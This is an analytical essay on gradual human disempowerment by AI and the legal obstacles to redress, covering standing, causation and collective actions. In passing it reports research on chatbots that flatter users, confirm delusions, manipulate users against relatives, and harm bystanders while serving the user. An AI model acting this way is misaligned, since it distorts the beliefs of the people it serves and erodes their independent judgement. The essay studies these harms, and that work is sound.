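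This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to spend their growing wealth on shaping public opinion, and governments to use AI to predict and stop unrest. Nobody has evidence about whether resistance or these efforts against it would prove stronger.

The dispute with Davidson matters less to the town's residents than it first appears, because a resident who is refused a flat has no more say if power has passed to the owners of a ranking company than if nobody holds it.

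Davidson's other objection matters more to them. He points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. AI leaders quarrelled publicly over this in November 2026, after *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate about whether people should willingly step aside. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against giving up control, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting this. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

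Castro sees Amodei as separating the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether they should do more of people's work. The two are hard to separate in the case of the council's model, because ranking planning objections is office work that also determines whose objections anyone reads.

### What people hand over in conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal loss of control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

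They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not count unless the person needs it for one of those things. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe case might be an assistant that confirms a delusion, or a user who trusts only the assistant's moral guidance. The letting agent, who regularly asks whom to believe and whether to forgive a friend, might count as moderate.

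Severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer still, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

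Severe potential for distorted beliefs is rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that show it. The researchers also found signs of actual distortion, of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A person's approval at the time is therefore poor evidence that handing over control did not harm them.

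The method cannot show the letting agent's decline, because it examines each conversation separately and does not follow anyone from month to month. It detects regret only if the user comes back and expresses it. The automatic ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that is not a very demanding test. All the data come from one company's chatbot, and there is no comparison with people who asked a friend.

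These rates also do not measure the disempowerment of a society. A resident could understand the town's planning rules, form her own view of a new road and write an objection that expresses it accurately. Under the study's definition, she is not disempowered. But if the council's model ranks her letter 400th and nobody reads that far, she has no influence. Sharma and colleagues recognise this difference and describe the loss that *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses as more permanent and structural, because it reduces people's capacity to express their values at all. They suggest that individual disempowerment could contribute to this loss. If people who let AI make their value judgements work faster than people who do not, they may win the jobs, and more of a society's work will then reflect values that nobody holds.

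### How helping one person can disempower another

An assistant can also take influence away from people who have never used it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure a person's empowerment by how much information her actions carry about what happens next. This measure is high when different actions lead to different results and zero when the result is the same whatever she does.

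Their example of a manager's scheduling assistant can be worked through with small numbers. Suppose a junior employee can ask for the only meeting room in the morning or the afternoon, and is equally likely to want either. If she always gets the slot she asks for, her request decides between two outcomes, so her empowerment is one bit. The manager's assistant then starts reserving the room for whole days in case he needs it. If it does this on half of all days, chosen at random, her empowerment falls to half a bit. If it does so every day, her empowerment falls to zero. Nobody told the assistant to obstruct her, and it may have no information about her.

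Yang and colleagues compare a trained assistant with a neutral one, such as one that acts at random. Their theorem concerns actions that help the user and harm the bystander by at least δ each. Suppose the trained assistant takes η more of these actions than the neutral one, and everything else it does helps the bystander by at most ε. The bystander loses overall if ηδ exceeds ε. For example, ten extra bookings that each harm her by half a bit outweigh four bits of help elsewhere.

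The theorem is nearly trivial, so the simulations matter more. The researchers trained assistants to help a user in small grid worlds with movable boxes, where a bystander also had goals to reach. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the damage depended heavily on what the researchers trained them to maximise. But the researchers designed these worlds to expose the problem, and the simulated bystander never adapted or complained.

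The bystander's loss of influence does not prove that anyone wronged them. The manager could have booked the room himself, and the new bakery also left the old one with fewer options. But the loss does weaken the claim that people chose to give up control, because the employee lost the room to an assistant that the manager chose.

### Whether anyone has done wrong

The case against calling this a harm is strongest if everyone affected also made the choice. Suppose the town has 1,000 residents, and each can let an AI agent handle all their dealings with the council, the bank and the landlord. Each handover saves that resident time worth £50 a year, but it also makes the town's institutions a little less used to answering to people, which costs every resident the equivalent of 10 pence a year. Anyone who hands over is therefore £49.90 better off than if they hadn't, whatever the others do.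 But if all 1,000 do so, each gains £50 and loses £100.

This is an ordinary collective action problem, in which everyone chooses freely and benefits from their own choice, but all of them end up worse off. Each resident agreed to one handover and had no say over the other 999, and people who move to the town later will have agreed to none. But the result depends on the assumed cost of 10 pence per handover to each resident. At 4 pence, each resident would lose £40 and come out ahead, and if AI made the institutions better, as Davidson thinks it might, the cost could be negative. Nobody knows the true figure, because influence over a town has no market price.

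Even a real loss is not a harm in Feinberg's sense unless somebody acted wrongly. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that tiny contributions can be wrong. He imagined a thousand torturers who each turn up the current on one victim a thousand times, causing severe pain. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns up the current once on every victim. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it obvious that they were still acting wrongly.

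The bank manager in the town is in a different position, because severe pain is certainly bad, whereas people disagree about whether the rankings leave the town worse off. Knowledge also matters. Under Parfit's principle for such cases, people act wrongly if they know that enough others are acting the same way to cause suffering together. The bank manager does not know how many of the town's decisions depend on rankings, because nobody counts them. By this reasoning, the early handovers wronged nobody. If the monitoring agency that Smuha proposes published a count every year, the next organisation to buy a model would know what it was contributing to and would have less of an excuse.

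Some steps may also matter far more than others. Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that if many small steps add up to a noticeable harm, at least one of them must make a noticeable difference. In the town, that step might be the retirement of the last officer who can assess planning objections without the model. A council that let this happen without training a successor would be easier to criticise than one that had only bought software.

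The residents can therefore suffer a serious loss before anyone has wronged them. Once the loss is visible, most of the responsibility falls on whoever could coordinate a response, such as the council or the national legislature. Coordination becomes harder as AI agents start dealing with one another. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. The town's institutions could still agree on rules for their own models, but not for every agent that residents send to deal with them.

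### Interests that might cover the loss

Competition law already deals with power that builds up through lawful choices. A company may become dominant by selling a better product, but EU law then forbids it to abuse that position. If one company supplied all the town's ranking models, the authorities could stop it from unfairly locking in its customers. Authorities can also act when rivals coordinate through software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program used landlords' private data to recommend rents. But organisations that independently buy similar software have not formed a cartel. And the customers here are the bank, the council and the housing association, not the residents they rank. The residents would have no more say even if the market were healthy, with five competing suppliers.

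Voting rights belong to the residents. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court required states to draw legislative districts with roughly equal populations, so that one person's vote would count about as much as another's. This rule protects a vote's weight relative to other votes. If models in effect make the council's decisions, every vote loses influence equally, so no voter has less than a neighbour.

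*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a possible outcome in which people still vote and officials still hold formal authority, but AI systems make the real decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not a forecast based on any real government.

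An interest in democratic self-government would fit better, and courts already protect parts of it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), an English judge quashed the housing minister's refusal to let a company dig for gravel on farmland, because the housing minister had in effect left the decision to the agriculture minister. A council whose staff always followed the model's ranking could face the same complaint. But a judge would look at one decision at a time, and a council whose staff occasionally overruled the model could probably defend itself.

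Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in its 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty. It held that the right to vote includes a right to a parliament that still has enough left to decide, and that individual voters can bring a complaint if a treaty gives away too much. This is probably the closest any court has come to recognising an interest in not losing control step by step. But the judges could read the treaty before Germany ratified it and see which powers it transferred. A court considering the town's case would have only a series of software purchases to examine, and two of the three buyers were never accountable to the town's voters.

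## Who may sue, and how cause is proved when each share is small

Germany's Constitutional Court could hear the Lisbon case because each voter could complain of losing part of the right to vote. A resident of the town with the ranking models would find it harder to sue. She would need standing, the legal entitlement to bring a claim, which courts usually grant only to people whom the defendant has affected personally. She would then have to prove that the defendant caused her loss, which is difficult when AI has made only a small difference to each of millions of people.

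### False alerts that nobody read

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check with TransUnion, whose report warned that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, under a federal statute that allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation, without proof of loss. A jury awarded them more than $60 million.

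In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that most of the 8,185 people with false alerts in their TransUnion files had no standing to claim damages. The majority required a harm with a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as physical injury, lost money, a damaged reputation or an intrusion on privacy. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of these people to other businesses, which was similar enough to defamation to count as a concrete harm. The other 6,332 had no standing to claim damages because no business had received their alerts. A risk of future harm can justify an order to stop the conduct if the risk is imminent and substantial, but it cannot support a claim for damages.

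The trainee lawyer is in much the same position as the 6,332. She may one day lose a job because she can't draft a contract, but until then she has only a risk. The woman who asked about the maternity ward would have standing if the wrong answer had led her to pay for a private clinic, but not if it had no adverse effect on her. A man who was refused a flat could sue over the model that ranked him. His neighbours object to how the town is run, but everybody there shares that complaint, and federal courts generally leave such complaints to politics.

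For gradual manipulation, a lawyer could look to alienation of affections, an old tort that a few states still recognise. It lets a deserted husband or wife sue whoever lured the spouse away. An assistant that turns a man against his sister does something similar, but the person with the claim would be the sister, and the tort protects only marriages.

The decision also limits the fourth view in the United States. Congress can let people sue over an existing harm, but it cannot make something a harm just by passing a statute. If Congress promised $1,000 to everyone who had used a sycophantic chatbot, federal courts would still turn away users who could not show that the flattery had affected them.

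Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, call this a usurpation of legislative power. They note that the privacy torts the majority treated as traditional grew out of an 1890 law review article, and that courts took decades to accept them. Courts would likewise need time to accept a right to unimpaired judgement. They also note that state courts do not have the same restrictive rules, so a state legislature could still create such a claim for its own courts.

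### An association with no qualifying member

The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem over climate change, which affects everybody. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members, whose average age was 73, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves are particularly dangerous for older women.

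The four women's own complaints failed. Each had to show that she was highly exposed to the effects of climate change and had a pressing need for individual protection, a threshold the judges called especially high. Heatwaves had made the women's lives harder, but none had shown a critical medical condition that reasonable precautions could not relieve. One had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat.

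The association was allowed to proceed, and it won. It had to be lawfully established, exist to defend people's human rights, and be genuinely qualified to represent those under threat. It did not have to show that any member would have passed the test for individuals. Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, contrasts the high threshold for individuals with the mostly formal criteria for associations. The judges were concerned that letting everyone affected by climate change sue would put no limit on who could ask a court to change government policy, but that letting nobody sue would leave even obvious failures unreviewed.

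The judges also gave weight to future generations, who will suffer most from today's decisions and have no part in making them. This reasoning fits aggregate disempowerment well, because people who move to a town in twenty years have no vote on its ranking models now. An association of chatbot users could also argue that a state had failed to protect them from gradual manipulation, since the right to private life covers well-being as well as health. Deskilling would be harder to fit under well-being unless it seriously affected people's lives. Epistemic degradation would be harder still, because the judges ruled out abstract complaints about a general deterioration in living conditions.

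These would all be complaints against a government, since nobody can sue a company in this court. The judges also tied their rule for associations to climate change, where governments had accepted the science. In 2025 the court refused to let associations complain about toxic waste illegally dumped around Naples, although some individual residents won. After that refusal, it probably won't let associations complain about sycophancy either.

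### Representative actions in the EU

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, sue companies on behalf of consumers. The company must have broken one of the EU laws the directive lists, which include the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, in a way that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. An association that only wants a court to stop the practice need not prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless.

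A consumer association could therefore ask a court to stop a chatbot from using prohibited manipulative techniques, without having to find the letting agent. But it could not win her compensation for weakened judgement, because the directive provides a procedure and does not change which interests are protected. The directive does not help the trainee, since a lawyer using her firm's software is not a consumer. The bank's borrowers are consumers, so an association could act if the bank ignored their rights under article 22 of the GDPR. The directive does not cover residents who object to the council's planning model, because they are acting as citizens rather than consumers.

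A collective action's value against epistemic degradation depends on finding a specific rule that the company has broken. In October 2025 the campaign group Bits of Freedom won an order against Meta in Amsterdam under Dutch rules on collective actions. Meta had to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed that did not rely on profiling, and had to preserve that choice. A national election was weeks away, but Bits of Freedom did not have to prove that a feed had changed any votes. The Digital Services Act expressly requires a feed without profiling, but it contains no comparable rule about the order in which a chatbot presents arguments on pensions.

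### Two hundred thousand extra failures

Suppose 10 million people use AI at work, and 22% of them fail a test of what they can do without it. If AI did not exist, 20% would have failed. AI has therefore caused 200,000 extra failures, on top of 2 million that would have happened anyway. Suppose also that each failure costs the person €1,000 in retraining, so AI has caused €200 million of loss. (All these figures are invented.)

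One person who failed sues the companies. Her result doesn't show whether she is among the 200,000 who failed because of AI, so the chance that AI caused her failure is 2/22, or about 9%. English and American civil courts generally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. She therefore loses, as would anyone else who failed and sued, and the companies pay nothing even though everybody agrees that AI caused €200 million of loss.

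If the failure rate is *a* without AI and *b* with it, the chance that AI caused a particular failure is (*b* − *a*)/*b*. This exceeds 50%, the threshold a claimant must prove, only if AI more than doubles the rate. Suppose the rate without AI is 20%. If it rises to 39% with AI, every claimant would lose and the companies would pay nothing. If it rises to 41%, all 4.1 million people who failed could win in full, and the companies would pay €4.1 billion, about twice the €2.1 billion loss that AI caused.

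The formula assumes that AI helped nobody to pass. Some of the trials with AI tutors found benefits, so that assumption may be wrong. If AI caused 500,000 people to fail and helped 300,000 others to pass, the failure rate would remain 22%, but the chance that AI caused a particular failure would be about 23%, which is still too low for the claimant to win.

Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce keeps the ordinary rule, under which the main test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the Taskforce expects experts to investigate opaque systems by experiment, for example by reviewing prompts and testing different scenarios. Such experiments could explain a wrong answer about a maternity ward, but they could not show whether someone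 who had used AI for two years would otherwise have passed a test.

But the Taskforce suggests that courts might approach causation differently where science cannot establish what would have happened otherwise (quoted in Deka Chambers, *You could be liable for not using AI*, 2026).

### Paying according to probability

Under proportional liability, a defendant pays each claimant according to the probability that it caused the loss. The 2.2 million people who failed would each receive about €91, for a total of €200 million, which equals the loss that AI caused. The companies would then have a good reason to reduce the harm, but two million people would be paid for failures that AI did not cause, and the 200,000 whom it did harm would recover only an eleventh of their loss. Nobody would sue alone for €91, so this rule would also need some kind of collective claim.

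English courts have usually rejected this approach for physical injuries. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury after he fell from a tree. There was a 75% chance that he would have been disabled even with the right treatment. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of full damages for the disability, but the House of Lords held that he should get nothing for it.

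The House of Lords made an exception in *Fairchild* (2002) for workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed the men to asbestos, and science could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The court held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Mills & Reeve report that the Taskforce sees no reason why this could not apply to AI. But asbestos had clearly caused the men's illness, and the only doubt was which employer's. In the skills example, it is doubtful whether AI contributed to a particular failure at all.

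Reversing the burden of proof would also change less than it might seem. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposed a reversal for some high-risk systems when the EU was considering its AI Liability Directive, and wanted the directive to cover systemic harms. But if the companies in the example had to prove that AI did not cause a failure, they could point out that ten failures in eleven would have happened without it.

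### Dividing liability between companies

Market-share liability deals with a different uncertainty, about which defendant caused the harm. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed tumours as an adult. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the pills. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved it could not have made her mother's pills.

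On its own, this rule does not help the people who failed the test, because they still cannot show that any AI was responsible. Combined with proportional liability, it would divide the €200 million by share of users, so a company with half the users would pay €100 million. But the pills were chemically the same, whereas chatbots can differ in their effects even when they run on the same model, as in the Turkish school experiment. Dividing damages by number of users would therefore make a careful company pay for its rivals' designs. Most users also know which chatbot they used, so they need the rule less than Sindell did. The rule would better suit the woman reading about the maternity ward, because she cannot know which models wrote the dozen articles, but she would still need a loss to claim for.

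English law also has the principle of material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya explain that it applies when several parties carelessly contributed to a single harm and no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one of which uses AI, that carelessly release equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. The fish farmer with forty plants upstream might therefore have a better case in England than the ordinary rule suggests.

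However, Deka Chambers says the principle applies only if the damage would not have happened without the wrongdoers' combined actions. Most of the failures would have happened even without any AI company, so those claims fail again. The principle fits aggregate disempowerment better, because the housing association, the bank and the council each contributed to one shared loss. But a court would first need a claimant with standing, and a reason to consider each purchase of a ranking model careless.

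Cooter and Porat's proposal would put more pressure on the companies by making each one liable for all the harm above an acceptable level, whoever caused it. If a regulator accepted a failure rate of 21%, each company would owe €100 million for the 100,000 failures above that rate. The aim is to make all the companies reduce the harm so that none has to pay. However, a small company that had done its part could still be ruined if larger ones did not do theirs.

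### Duties that need no individual victim

The European Commission or an American state can seek a fine without identifying the 200,000, because neither has to trace anybody's failure to AI first. A fine of €200 million would match the loss, though authorities rarely calculate fines that way. The people who failed would get none of the money unless a legislature set it aside for something like retraining.

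The judges in the Swiss case applied a test of cause that would suit such duties. They required only that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome" or reducing the harm, and did not ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. They also rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter, because each state is responsible for its own share. A legislature could adopt the same test for AI companies. A company that refused to offer a teaching mode would then have broken its duty if the mode would probably have prevented half the extra failures, even if no user could prove that it would have prevented her own.

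### Other causes

The example assumes that 20% of people would have failed without AI, but researchers would have to estimate that figure. Some people might also have lost months of school in the pandemic or grown up with social media. If those things explain half of the rise to 22%, AI caused only 100,000 failures, and the chance that it caused a particular failure falls to about 4.5%.

Causes can also work together. Suppose that, of the 200,000 extra failures, 60,000 happened because of AI alone, 60,000 because of poor schooling alone, and 80,000 only because of the two combined. Removing AI would have prevented 140,000 failures, and so would better schooling. A court that attributed to each cause every failure it was necessary for would award damages for 280,000 failures, which is more than the total loss.

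AI agents that act with little supervision make responsibility even harder to divide. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) mathematically models groups in which people and fairly autonomous agents influence one another. It proves that no system for assigning responsibility to individual members can always satisfy all four of its conditions, which include that nobody is responsible for more than they could foresee and that responsibility for every outcome is fully shared out. This is less of a problem for tort law, which has never fully shared out responsibility for every outcome and leaves many losses, like the older bakery's, with whoever suffers them. But the theorem supports making organisations jointly responsible when their agents deal with one another, as they might in the town.

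### Evidence that would help

Researchers can estimate a product's effects more easily when it reaches some places before others. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the staggered timing to show that it worsened students' mental health, especially depression. ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, so researchers have had fewer such comparisons. But developers often introduce new features gradually. If they chose the order of countries or cities at random and published it, researchers could compare people's skills in places with and without a feature.

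Long randomised trials would give better evidence, but they would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 22%, a trial would need about 6,500 people in each of two groups. It would need more if many people dropped out or if the group without AI used a rival's chatbot. Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers had 52 people in total. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could run such a large trial more easily than a university could.

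Company logs could change the result for individual claimants by showing how each used the product. Suppose 500,000 of the 10 million people let AI do nearly everything, and their failure rate rose from 20% to 45%. That rise would account for 125,000 of the 200,000 extra failures. The chance that AI caused a heavy user's failure would be 25/45, or about 56%, so all 225,000 heavy users who failed could win under the ordinary rule. For everyone else, the chance would fall to about 4%. Logs alone could not prove that AI caused the heavy users' higher failure rate, because people with weaker skills may rely on AI more, but logs from a randomised trial could.

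Claimants can get this information only with the company's cooperation or a court order. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that a claimant cannot always carry the whole burden of proof when only the other side has the evidence, although it was referring to governments. American judges can already order large-scale disclosure. In a copyright dispute with the *New York Times* and other publishers, a federal court required OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Anonymous conversations would be little use in a case about skills, because an expert would have to match each person's use of AI to their test results. The expert would also want a result from before the person began to rely on AI, and few employers have run such tests.
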